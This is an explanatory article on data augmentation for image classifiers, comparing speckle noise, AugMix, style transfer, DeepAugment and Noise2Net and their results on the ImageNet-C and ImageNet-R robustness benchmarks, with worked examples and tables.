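# Data augmentation by perturbing a network's activations: what it does and does not do for robustness to distribution shift

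## Image classifiers, distribution shift and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "lighthouse" or "strawberry". Classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs often do much worse on blurred photographs or paintings of the same objects, even though people recognise both easily. A common remedy is data augmentation, in which engineers make altered copies of the training pictures, keep the original labels, and train the classifier on the copies as well. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which makes the copies by having a second neural network redraw each picture while randomly disturbing that network. Researchers disagree about how well such copies prepare a classifier for new kinds of picture, and about why they help when they do.

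### How a classifier works

To a computer, a colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A neural network turns the grid into a label by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the results to the next layer. These results are the network's activations, also called features, and they differ from picture to picture, while the weights stay fixed after training. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

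Most layers in the classifiers discussed here perform convolution. A convolutional layer has small grids of weights, called filters, which are learned during training. It slides each filter across the picture and computes a weighted sum at every position. For example, a 3×3 filter might have a left column of all −1, a middle column of all 0 and a right column of all 1. The sum is zero over a patch of even grey, and 3 × (200 − 10) = 570 over a patch with a dark left side (value 10) and a bright right side (value 200). The filter therefore produces a map of one kind of vertical edge, where dark changes to bright from left to right. Later layers apply filters to the maps from earlier ones, so their activations can respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

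The usual test model in this literature is ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers and about 25.5 million weights. It belongs to a family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and that won that year's ImageNet classification contest. Very deep networks had been hard to train, and He and colleagues addressed this with shortcut connections. A group of layers computes a correction F(x) to its input x and passes on F(x) + x, so the group only has to learn what to change. *WHO-Hand Hygiene Gesture Classification System* (2021), which like many applied projects starts from a pretrained ResNet-50, describes the layout as a first convolutional layer of 64 filters, each 7×7, followed by a long run of three-layer blocks with shortcuts around them. Because ResNet-50 is widely used as a test model, results from different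 groups are at least roughly comparable.

Training starts from random weights. The computer runs labelled pictures through the network, compares the scores with the correct labels, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error, many times over. The pictures usually come from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest version, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images held back for testing. The organisers gathered candidate images from Flickr and search engines, then paid online workers to confirm that each one contained the intended object. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of the validation images wrong, counting only its top answer.

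### When the pictures change

Validation images closely resemble training images because the same kind of search produced both, but the images a classifier receives in use may not resemble them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) define the kind discussed here as a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same, where X is the image and Y is the label. The model receives different images, but the correct label for a given image stays the same.

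A photograph of a lighthouse can change in several ways and still be a picture of a lighthouse. Blurring it removes the fine detail of the brickwork but leaves the tower and its colours. A watercolour copy replaces the surface texture of stone, sea and sky with brushwork, though the outline may be nearly the same. A new photograph taken from the foot of the building, looking up, shows the brickwork as sharply as before, but the tower now tapers steeply and fills the frame. These changes affect different properties of the image, so a method that makes a classifier robust to one may not help with the others.

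Even a mild shift can lower accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could and searched Flickr for pictures taken just after ImageNet's collection period. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14% across a wide range of networks, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Part of that fall may come from how the new pictures were chosen. A later analysis by Engstrom and colleagues put the fall at 3.6% after correcting for statistical bias in the selection.

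If engineers knew which shift was coming, they could collect examples of it and train on those, but often they don't know. Hendrycks and colleagues mention classifiers for diabetic eye disease that worked in the laboratory and then did worse in clinics in Thailand. Augmentation is appealing in this situation because engineers only need to know some changes that leave an image's label intact, such as mirroring a photograph of a lighthouse.

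Data augmentation is expected to help because training strengthens any pattern that separates the classes in the training pictures, whether or not that pattern holds elsewhere. Suppose the grain of painted brick identifies lighthouses as reliably as the shape of the tower does. Then nothing in the training pictures favours the shape. If copies are added with the grain scrambled and the label unchanged, weights that depend on the grain start to produce errors, so training shifts the classifier towards whatever the copies left intact. If that includes the tower's shape, the classifier should also do better on a watercolour of a lighthouse, even though the training set contains no watercolours. This last step is doubtful, because a large network may have room to learn the scrambled copies as a separate case and keep using the grain in other pictures.

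### ImageNet-C: the same photographs, damaged

Two test sets carry most of the argument. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the older one, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the ImageNet validation photographs and wrote programs to degrade them in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise and impulse noise;
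- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption comes at five strengths, from barely visible to severe, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. The programs vary the corruption where possible, so no two photographs get the same fog. The images are stored as lightly compressed JPEGs, so those in the noise category also have slight compression damage.

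Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to train on clean ImageNet images and not on the 15 test corruptions, because training on those would make a model look more robust than it is. Researchers may add other distortions during training. The benchmark also includes four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), so some later papers count 19.

Raw error rates are awkward to average over such a mixture, because heavy noise hides an object far more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network from 2012. For a corruption c, write E(s, c) for the classifier's error rate at strength s, and A(s, c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error is

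CE(c) = 100 × [E(1, c) + E(2, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + A(2, c) + … + A(5, c)]

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the plain average of the 15 values of CE. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

With Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error averages 88.6% over the five strengths. ResNet-50 has a CE of 80, so its own average error must be 0.80 × 88.6, or about 70.9%. The same step works for any corruption:

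| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 70.9% |
| Elastic stretching | 64.6% | 85 | 54.9% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 32.2% |

ResNet-50's mCE over all 15 corruptions is 76.7, which is easy to misread as an error rate. Undoing the division by AlexNet's error for each corruption gives an average error of about 61%, compared with 23.9% on the clean photographs. The table also shows that ResNet-50 has a worse CE for elastic stretching than for Gaussian noise, even though it makes far fewer mistakes on the stretched pictures, because AlexNet handled stretching fairly well.

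A network can also have a low mCE simply because it is more accurate overall. To isolate the effect of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's clean error before dividing. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%, so ResNet-50's score for Gaussian noise is (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5), or 104 on the same scale. Its average over all corruptions is 105.0. By this measure, ResNet-50 loses slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does, and its better mCE comes from its lower clean error.

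### ImageNet-R: the same objects, drawn and sewn

Hendrycks and colleagues collected ImageNet-R to test a shift that was not generated by a program. It contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 of the ImageNet classes. A rendition is a depiction other than an ordinary photograph of the object itself, such as a cartoon, a tattoo, an embroidery, a plush toy or a piece of origami. The researchers searched mainly on Flickr, pairing class names with types of rendition ("lighthouse cartoon"). Paid annotators picked out the true examples, and graduate students then removed images that had wrong labels or deserved more than one. The set also includes line drawings from an earlier collection.

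ImageNet-R is limited to 200 classes partly because some objects, such as strawberries, are easier to find in art than others, such as radiators. The selection also avoids classes that annotators could not reliably tell apart in drawings, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. Because such similar classes are not both included, mistakes on ImageNet-R tend to be serious.

Renditions count as unseen for a classifier trained on ImageNet because ImageNet's annotators were told to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings". Hendrycks and colleagues cite Deng's dissertation, *Large Scale Visual Recognition* (2012), for this instruction. The rule kept out most renditions, but not all. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a program to tell renditions from natural images and ran it on the ImageNet training set. It labelled about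 1.2% of the images, or some 15,000, as renditions, and 0.4% at a much stricter setting. Either share is far too small to make renditions familiar to a classifier trained on ImageNet. The test set, ImageNet-R, also contains some images that are not clearly renditions. Of 1,000 that Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled by hand, 859 were renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous, a group that under their rules includes tattoos with a good deal of skin showing.

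Classifiers trained on pictures gathered wholesale from the web, however, may already have seen the kinds of images used in these tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 7.9% of a web collection of 200 million images, or about 16 million pictures, were renditions. Li and colleagues raise the same problem with ImageNet-C, since blur and compression damage are common online. Recent models' scores on that test are levelling off near the top, and a high score no longer shows whether a model copes with new distortions or has simply trained on these. Both tests still measure robustness to unfamiliar kinds of images only for models whose training pictures were filtered as ImageNet's were.

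### The gap between ordinary and shifted error

A rendition has no clean original to compare it with, as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) points out in explaining its own use of the test. The usual baseline is ImageNet-200, the ordinary validation photographs of the same 200 classes. ResNet-50 gets 7.9% of those wrong and 63.9% of ImageNet-R. The gap is the second figure minus the first, 56.0 percentage points. (The 7.9% is so far below the 23.9% for all of ImageNet because the task is easier, with fewer classes and fewer near-twins among them.)

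The gap compares errors on different pictures, so it includes the effect of anything that makes one set harder than the other, such as odd poses or crowded compositions, as well as the effect of style. A worse classifier can also have a smaller gap. One with errors of 30% and 70% would have a gap of only 40 points but would be worse than ResNet-50 on both sets. The gap is therefore best read alongside the two error rates. A related measure, effective robustness, measures how far a model's accuracy on shifted images exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary images would predict.

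### What the altered copies teach

There are three views of what ResNet-50 learns from altered copies of its training pictures when an augmentation lowers its error on ImageNet-R. The first is that training on enough different distortions, from DeepAugment or simpler recipes such as AugMix, makes the classifier depend less on surface detail in general, so it copes with changes that nobody anticipated. If so, gains should appear even on distortions that look nothing like those in the copies. The second is that the classifier learns to handle certain distortions and improves on a test to the extent that the test contains similar ones. Gains should then shrink as the test distortions become less like those in the copies. The third is that the classifier learns rather little from the copies, and its performance under shift depends mostly on the range of real pictures in its training set. In that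 case, adding the right real pictures should help far more than altering the existing ones.

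## How the augmentation methods make their training images

How plausible each of these views is depends partly on what the altered copies look like, which differs considerably between methods. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) divides augmentation methods into two groups. Rule-based methods, such as speckle noise and AugMix, apply fixed image operations like rotation or added noise. Model-guided methods, such as style transfer and DeepAugment, use a second neural network to change pictures or generate new ones.

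A row of four pixels is enough to show how most of the augmentation methods work. Suppose the row crosses a white lighthouse under a dark sky. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the row's brightness values are (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2), and the two middle pixels are the lighthouse.

### Noise

Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by 1 + x, where x is drawn separately for each pixel from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the four draws are 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, the row (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.22, 0.64, 0.88, 0.16). The same draw of 0.1 adds 0.02 to a dark pixel and 0.08 to a bright one, so the noise tends to be larger where the picture is brighter, as Hendrycks and Dietterich note. ImageNet-C's rules allow researchers to train on speckle noise, although it looks much like the three kinds of noise in the test.

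Gaussian noise is added to the pixel instead of multiplying it. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, write the noisy picture as

clip(x + δ), with δ drawn from N(0, σ²) separately for each pixel

where "clip" moves any value below 0 up to 0 and any value above 1 down to 1. Training proceeds in batches, small groups of pictures that the computer processes before each adjustment of the weights. Rusak and colleagues add noise to half of each batch and leave the other half clean, to protect accuracy on ordinary photographs.

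Only one setting, the noise strength σ, matters a great deal. Earlier attempts to train on noise had mixed results, and Rusak and colleagues point out that one group that found no general benefit used far stronger noise than they did. Rusak and colleagues chose σ from nine values inspired by the noise in ImageNet-C. That range is sensible, but it makes the training images more like the test images, so a good score is harder to interpret.

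### AugMix

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) starts from a list of simple operations, including rotating the picture, shifting it sideways, posterising (cutting the number of brightness levels) and solarising (inverting every pixel above a certain brightness). The list comes from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for good combinations of operations. *AugMix* drops contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (blanking out part of the picture) because they overlap with ImageNet-C. It also leaves out all noise and blur.

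Applying many operations one after another gives variety, but the picture soon drifts far from the original and stops looking realistic. AugMix therefore runs three short chains side by side, each with one to three random operations at random strengths, and averages the results:

x_aug = w₁ · chain₁(x) + w₂ · chain₂(x) + w₃ · chain₃(x)

x_augmix = m · x + (1 − m) · x_aug

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive numbers that add up to 1. The number m comes from a Beta distribution. At the default setting, every value of m between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so on average half of the finished copy is the untouched photograph.

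Suppose the first chain shifts the lighthouse row one pixel to the right and fills the gap with black, giving (0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8). The second solarises it with a threshold of 0.5, which turns the tower's 0.8 into 0.2 and gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The third posterises it to two levels, giving (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). With weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is (0.04, 0.29, 0.59, 0.44), and with m = 0.4 the final row is about (0.10, 0.49, 0.67, 0.34). The tower is still visible in the final row, with a faint ghost to its right, even though the second chain erased it.

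Most augmentation methods treat an altered copy as one more labelled picture. AugMix in its full form uses the copies differently. For each photograph the computer makes two copies and obtains three sets of class probabilities from the classifier, p for the original and q and r for the copies. Training then reduces the loss

L(p, y) + λ · JS(p, q, r)

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label y a low probability. The second, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the three predictions differ and is zero when they are identical; λ sets its weight. It is the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the three predictions from their mean, M = (p + q + r)/3. For p, that divergence is the sum over classes of p · log(p/M). If the classifier gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on both copies, with the rest going to one other class,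 M is (0.7, 0.3) and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.054.

The correct label is therefore applied only to the original photograph. The copies affect training only through the extra loss, which penalizes the network when its predictions for the copies and the original differ. In tests on small corrupted pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues found that the mixing and the extra loss each lowered the error, and that using both lowered it further. Because full AugMix includes the extra loss, its score doesn't isolate the contribution of the pictures.

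### Style transfer

Noise and AugMix change pixels directly, while style transfer changes the activations a picture produces in a network and then turns them back into a picture. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (Huang and Belongie, 2017) runs a photograph and a painting through the first layers of VGG-19, a convolutional classifier whose weights stay fixed. Each filter in a layer produces one map of activations, called a channel. If a filter detects a certain kind of brushstroke, its channel will have a high average for any painting full of those strokes, wherever they are on the canvas.

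Huang and Belongie treat the mean and the standard deviation of each channel as carrying the style. The pattern of high and low values within the channel carries the layout. Their formula, adaptive instance normalisation or AdaIN, replaces the first and keeps the second:

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Here x is a channel computed from the photograph, y is the same channel computed from the painting, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions in the channel. If the photograph's channel has activations (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2), their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.3. If the painting's channel has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives (0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5). The high values are still in the middle, but they differ less from the low ones. The same formula applies to every channel, with different means and standard deviations,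 so some kinds of texture become stronger across the whole picture and others weaker.

A second network, the decoder, turns the altered activations back into pixels. Huang and Belongie trained it on roughly 80,000 photographs and as many paintings. Its loss has one part for output whose activations stray from the altered ones, and another for output whose channel means and standard deviations differ from the painting's. A strength setting α then controls how far the change goes:

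T(c, s, α) = g((1 − α) · f(c) + α · AdaIN(f(c), f(s)))

where c is the photograph, s the painting, f the fixed layers of VGG-19 and g the decoder. At α = 0 the decoder tries to return the photograph as it was. At α = 0.5 the example channel would be halfway between the two versions, (0.35, 0.75, 0.75, 0.35).

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, turned this into an augmentation method. They made one stylised version of each ImageNet picture at full strength (α = 1), using the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. Because the paintings are unrelated to the labels, local texture no longer predicts the class well, while the overall shape mostly survives.

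Hendrycks and colleagues later tested this method against AugMix and found that an even balance between content and style gave slightly better results on ImageNet-C than full style. Siedel and colleagues restyle images during training, so a photograph can have a new style in each epoch (one full pass through the training set).

### DeepAugment

DeepAugment also works on activations. It perturbs a working image-to-image network and keeps whatever image the network produces, rather than matching the activations to a target such as a painting's statistics.

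*The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses two existing networks, EDSR and CAE. Lim, Son and colleagues designed EDSR to reconstruct a large, detailed picture from a small one (*Enhanced Deep Residual Networks for Single Image Super-Resolution*, 2017). It has 43 million weights, more than ResNet-50, arranged in 32 blocks with shortcuts around them like ResNet-50's. CAE, by Theis and colleagues, is a compressive autoencoder, which encodes a picture as a compact code and rebuilds the picture from it. Both networks, when unperturbed, return a picture that closely resembles the input, though EDSR's is larger.

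The published pseudocode does the following:

1. Load the network's trained weights.
2. Draw a random subset from a list of weight distortions and apply them one after another. The list includes negating weights, setting them to zero, and flipping or transposing them.
3. Take a photograph and draw a random subset from a second list, of distortions to the signal. This list includes GELU (a function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero), reversing the sign of activations under a random mask, and flipping the activations.
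4. Run the photograph through the network and apply the signal distortions between its layers.
5. Save the output as a new training picture with the photograph's label.
6. Before the next photograph, go back to step 1 with probability 0.05. Otherwise keep the disturbed weights and go to step 3.

Both lists are longer than these examples. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention convolving the signal, and dropout, which sets random activations to zero.

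The earlier 3×3 edge filter illustrates the weight distortions. It gives a large positive number where a picture changes from dark to bright going rightwards, and negating its weights makes that number negative. EDSR's blocks contain a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the edge may then vanish from the signal, while edges from bright to dark come through instead. Transposing the filter makes it detect changes from top to bottom. Later layers still combine these maps using weights learned from the correct ones, so the errors build up into odd colours, smears, false edges and other defects that vary with the photograph and the distortions.

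With a 0.05 probability of replacement at each photograph, a set of disturbed weights lasts for 20 photographs on average, which gives about 64,000 disturbed versions of each network over the whole ImageNet training set. The signal distortions are new for every photograph, so two photographs that share the same disturbed weights are still altered differently.

EDSR's layout probably helps keep the output recognisable. Each of its blocks adds a correction to its input, and Lim and colleagues multiply that correction by 0.1 before adding it, to keep training stable. If a distortion spoils one block, most of the signal still passes unharmed along the shortcut that carries the block's input forward. The shortcut does not protect against distortions of the signal between blocks, or of the layers before and after them.

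Hendrycks and colleagues run the whole training set once through EDSR and once through CAE. They then train the classifier on the clean photographs and both sets of copies together, about 3.84 million images in all. They call this combination DeepAugment, but they also test each network's copies separately.

### Noise2Net

Nothing in the procedure obviously requires a trained network, provided that the picture can get through an untrained one. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with Noise2Net, a variant with random weights. It consists of four blocks in a row, each of the form

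Block(x) = x + ε · f(x)

where f is a small convolutional network with random weights and ε sets the strength. The pictures get through because every block starts from its own input and only adds something to it. At ε = 0 the output is the original picture.

The lighthouse row shows what one such block does if f is a single random filter, say (−0.5, 0.3, 0.4). Each number in f(x) is −0.5 times the left neighbour, plus 0.3 times the pixel itself, plus 0.4 times the right neighbour, with zeros beyond the ends of the row:

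- first pixel: −0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38
- second pixel: −0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.46
- third pixel: −0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.08
- fourth pixel: −0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = −0.34

With ε = 0.5, half of each number goes onto the original pixel, and the row becomes (0.39, 1.03, 0.76, 0.03). The bright middle survives, but the tower is no longer evenly white and the sky is lighter on one side than on the other. The effect at other strengths, rounded to two places, is:

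| ε | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel | Fourth pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.375 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 1.03 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 1.15 | 0.74 | −0.06 |

Hendrycks and colleagues draw ε uniformly between 0.375 and 0.75. With this filter, the tower would stay brighter than the sky on both sides until ε reached about 1.3, when the first pixel would become brighter than the third. The real network has four blocks, processes colour and uses two-dimensional filters, so the effects accumulate and this limit does not apply to it.

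The example also shows how Noise2Net differs from speckle noise, which changes each pixel independently of its neighbours. Noise2Net applies one random rule across the whole picture, so every left-hand edge of the same kind changes in roughly the same way. Its copies therefore have consistent false shading and texture rather than grain.

Noise2Net makes new copies during training. An ordinary network applies the same weights to every picture in a batch, so it would distort them all in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore fed photographs to EDSR and CAE one at a time and saved the results. For Noise2Net they use grouped convolutions, which split the incoming channels into groups and give each group its own filters. For example, they stack a batch of five colour pictures into one input with 15 channels and divide it into five groups of three. Each picture then passes only through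 its own group's filters, so in effect five different random networks run in one pass.

The program draws new weights and a new ε for every batch, and all pictures in the batch share the same ε. Once per epoch it also redraws the filters' size and dilation, which is the spacing between the pixels that a filter combines.

### In what sense the augmentation is learned

DeepAugment uses two networks that were trained for other tasks. Lim and colleagues trained EDSR to enlarge pictures, and Theis and colleagues trained CAE to compress them. People wrote the lists of distortions, and the classifier's mistakes do not affect how the copies come out, so "model-guided" does not mean that a network learned to make useful training pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the distortions "were not carefully chosen", and they also call the choice of the two networks arbitrary.

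Noise2Net is not trained. People chose its layout and the range of ε, and everything else is random. On ImageNet-R it still did about as well as EDSR and CAE together, which suggests that what those two networks learned about photographs is not essential to the benefit, at least for renditions. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Noise2Net makes new copies for every batch, while the other two supply one fixed copy each. Some of Noise2Net's success could come from that, and a trained network that also made new copies for every batch might do better.

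Style transfer depends much more on training. The layers of VGG-19 provide channels whose averages capture style, and the decoder learns to produce images from them. The paintings were made by people, so they add information that the other methods lack. AugMix uses no network besides the classifier, but its operations come from a method that searched for good ones.

Adversarial noise training, another method that Rusak and colleagues propose, is a better example of learning in the stronger sense. A small four-layer network turns random numbers into noise and is trained to make the classifier's errors as large as possible. Training alternates between this network and the classifier, so here the classifier's weaknesses determine what the copies look like. A later method, AdversarialAugment, applies the same idea to perturbed image-to-image networks.

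AugMix's list of operations shows that it leaves out blur, which is one of the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C. DeepAugment's list is harder to compare with the test because it contains entries like "negate weights", which could produce almost any appearance. Hendrycks and colleagues describe DeepAugment's augmentations as disjoint from the test corruptions, and none of the listed distortions is one of the 15. Some of the saved pictures may still look blurred or noisy, and the only way to find out is to look at them.

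### Time, storage and number of copies

The methods also differ in how many versions of each photograph the classifier receives:

| Method | Network that makes the copies | Copies of each photograph | When the computer makes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | none | new each time | during training |
| AugMix | none | two new ones each time | during training |
| Stylized-ImageNet | trained encoder and decoder | one | beforehand |
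| DeepAugment | EDSR and CAE, trained for other tasks | two | beforehand |
| Noise2Net | untrained, random weights | new each time | during training |

Adding noise takes almost no computation, just one random number and one multiplication or addition per colour value. AugMix's image operations also take little computation, but its loss uses the classifier's predictions for three pictures instead of one, so each training step takes roughly three times the computation. Hendrycks and colleagues trained with AugMix for 180 epochs in their ImageNet experiments, making two copies of every photograph per epoch, or 360 different copies in total.

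The original method of style transfer is too slow to redraw a large training set, but Huang and Belongie's AdaIN is fast enough. They measured 0.027 seconds for a 256×256 picture on a graphics card of the time, so one card could redraw the ImageNet training set in under ten hours. The original method, by Gatys and colleagues, adjusts the pixels of each picture step by step and took about 14 seconds, so the same job would last about 210 days. Geirhos and colleagues give this difference in speed as one reason for choosing AdaIN. Analysing the painting takes about a third of AdaIN's time. Siedel and colleagues save most of that by using only 1,000 paintings and storing their activations, which helps make it practical to apply new styles during training.

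EDSR needs far more computation than the classifier it helps train. Its 32 blocks hold about 38 million weights, and convolution uses each weight once at every position in the image. Even a 100×100-pixel input therefore takes about 380 billion multiplications, roughly a hundred times what ResNet-50 needs to classify a photograph. Running EDSR again in every epoch would account for most of the training computation. DeepAugment runs it once per photograph and saves the results, which other researchers can use to train any number of classifiers.

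The two sets of copies contain about 2.56 million pictures. Storing them uncompressed at 224×224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet classifiers, would take about 386 gigabytes, though JPEG files would take much less. One pass through the enlarged training set also takes three times as many steps as a pass through the clean photographs alone. Noise2Net needs no storage for copies, but it runs its four blocks on every training batch.

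DeepAugment's distortions vary enormously across the training set, but each photograph has the same two distorted versions throughout training. A large classifier could in principle memorise these versions. Running AugMix on the saved images can reduce the problem. The two methods can be combined because DeepAugment produces ordinary image files and AugMix works at a different stage.

### When the label no longer fits

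All of these methods assume that an altered copy of an image still matches the original label. If it doesn't, the classifier trains on a mislabeled example. With noise, this risk depends almost entirely on how strong the noise is, because enough of it will hide any object.

Colour is riskier to change, because it sometimes decides the class. The *AugMix* paper shows a bird whose species appears to change when an augmentation swaps its colours. AugMix's list has no such operation, but Hendrycks and colleagues removed colour changes because they overlap with ImageNet-C. Style transfer at full strength replaces an image's colours and textures entirely. A stylised lemon may turn blue but keep the label "lemon", and its outline alone does not distinguish it well from an orange, another ImageNet class.

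Geirhos and colleagues provide some evidence of how much information stylising removes. When they trained and tested ResNet-50 on stylised pictures, the correct label was among its top five answers 79.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for ordinary photographs. The gap reflects both pictures that have lost their class and pictures in which the class is only harder to find. They also used the slower method by Gatys and colleagues to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and showed the resulting pictures to people. A substantial fraction seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

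DeepAugment has no such built-in limit. A random subset of distortions may be mild or may include several severe ones, and no step in the pseudocode checks the result before saving it. Hendrycks and colleagues show examples in which the object remains clear and describe the output as semantically consistent, but they don't report how often a person could still name the object. AugMix and Noise2Net are less likely to make the object unrecognizable because both add the original picture back into the copy. AugMix adds it with a random share m, and Noise2Net adds it at every block.

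DeepAugment's main protection against unrecognizable copies is that a third of its training set is clean photographs. If a copy is distorted beyond recognition, the classifier still trains on the original photograph with the same label. The ruined copy mostly wastes a training step, so such copies should do little harm as long as they are rare.

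## The case that varied distortions give real robustness

Training on noisy pictures prepares a classifier for noise, but nobody expects it to help much with watercolours. In their DeepAugment paper (released in 2020, published in 2021), Hendrycks and colleagues argue that training on a mixture of many distortions can also prepare a classifier for changes that no program simulated, such as the change from a photograph to an embroidery.

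The argument is that a network can rely on fragile cues, such as the grain of painted brick, that disappear when a picture is blurred or redrawn. A single kind of distortion makes only some of these cues unreliable, so training can replace them with others that are just as fragile. For example, speckle noise hides fine grain but hardly affects the average colour of a large area. When the distorted copies vary in many ways at once, few fragile cues remain useful in all of them, so training favours properties that survive nearly every distortion, such as the arrangement of an object's parts. Paintings and blurred snapshots usually preserve these properties too, or people would not recognise the objects in them. Gains on synthetic distortions should therefore carry over to real ones.

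Taori and colleagues had come to the opposite conclusion in 2020. They found that augmentation did not significantly improve robustness to the natural shift in the new ImageNet test photographs that Recht and colleagues had gathered. They also suggested that success on synthetic corruptions has little to do with robustness in the real world. A good score on ImageNet-C can't settle this dispute, because its corruptions are synthetic. To support the case for varied distortions, augmentation has to improve accuracy on unaltered photographs by more than its improvement on the original test set would predict.

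### Results on renditions and corruptions

Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with each augmentation in turn and measured its error on ordinary photographs of 200 classes, on renditions of the same classes (ImageNet-R), and on ImageNet-C:

| Training | Error on photographs | Error on renditions | mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 76.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 68.3 |
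| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 65.3 |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 69.3 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 53.6 |

With DeepAugment and AugMix together, the error on renditions falls by 10.7 percentage points, or about 3,200 of the 30,000 pictures, while the error on ordinary photographs rises slightly, from 7.9% to 8.0%. The improvement on renditions therefore can't come from better accuracy in general, and this is probably the best evidence against Taori and colleagues' conclusion. In contrast, using a larger network lowers both errors. ResNet-152, with 60 million weights and no special augmentation, has an error of 58.7% on renditions, about the same as ResNet-50 with AugMix, and 6.8% on ordinary photographs.

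Variety also seems to matter. Training with speckle noise lowers the error on renditions by only 1.8 points, and about 72% of its improvement on ImageNet-C comes from the three kinds of noise in that test. It does not change the corruption errors for zoom blur, fog and brightness. DeepAugment lowers the corruption error for all 15 corruptions, by an average of 33 points for the three kinds of noise and 12.5 for the other twelve. In plain error rates, ResNet-50 misclassifies 70.9% of pictures with Gaussian noise after ordinary training and about 43% after training with DeepAugment.

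Making the training pictures harder is not enough by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 from adversarial training, which changes each picture by tiny amounts chosen to cause as much error as possible. These changes are very effective at confusing a classifier, but they are all of one kind. The resulting network has errors of 25.1% on photographs and 68.6% on renditions, and an mCE of 94.0, so it is worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on all three. (Even so, its gap between photographs and renditions, 43.5 points, is the smallest of any ResNet-50 in the experiment.)

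Even the best ResNet-50 misclassifies more than half of the renditions. The ranking of the individual methods is also less certain than it appears in the table. On renditions, DeepAugment beats style transfer by 0.7 points and AugMix by 1.1, but each method has a single figure, with no estimate of how much it would change with different random starting weights. DeepAugment's lead over AugMix is larger on ImageNet-C, at 4.9 points of mCE.

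### How the gains from DeepAugment and AugMix add up

On renditions, AugMix alone lowers the error by 5.0 points and DeepAugment alone by 6.1. Together they lower it by 10.7, nearly the sum of the two. If both methods corrected the same mistakes, the combination's error would be close to DeepAugment's 57.8%.

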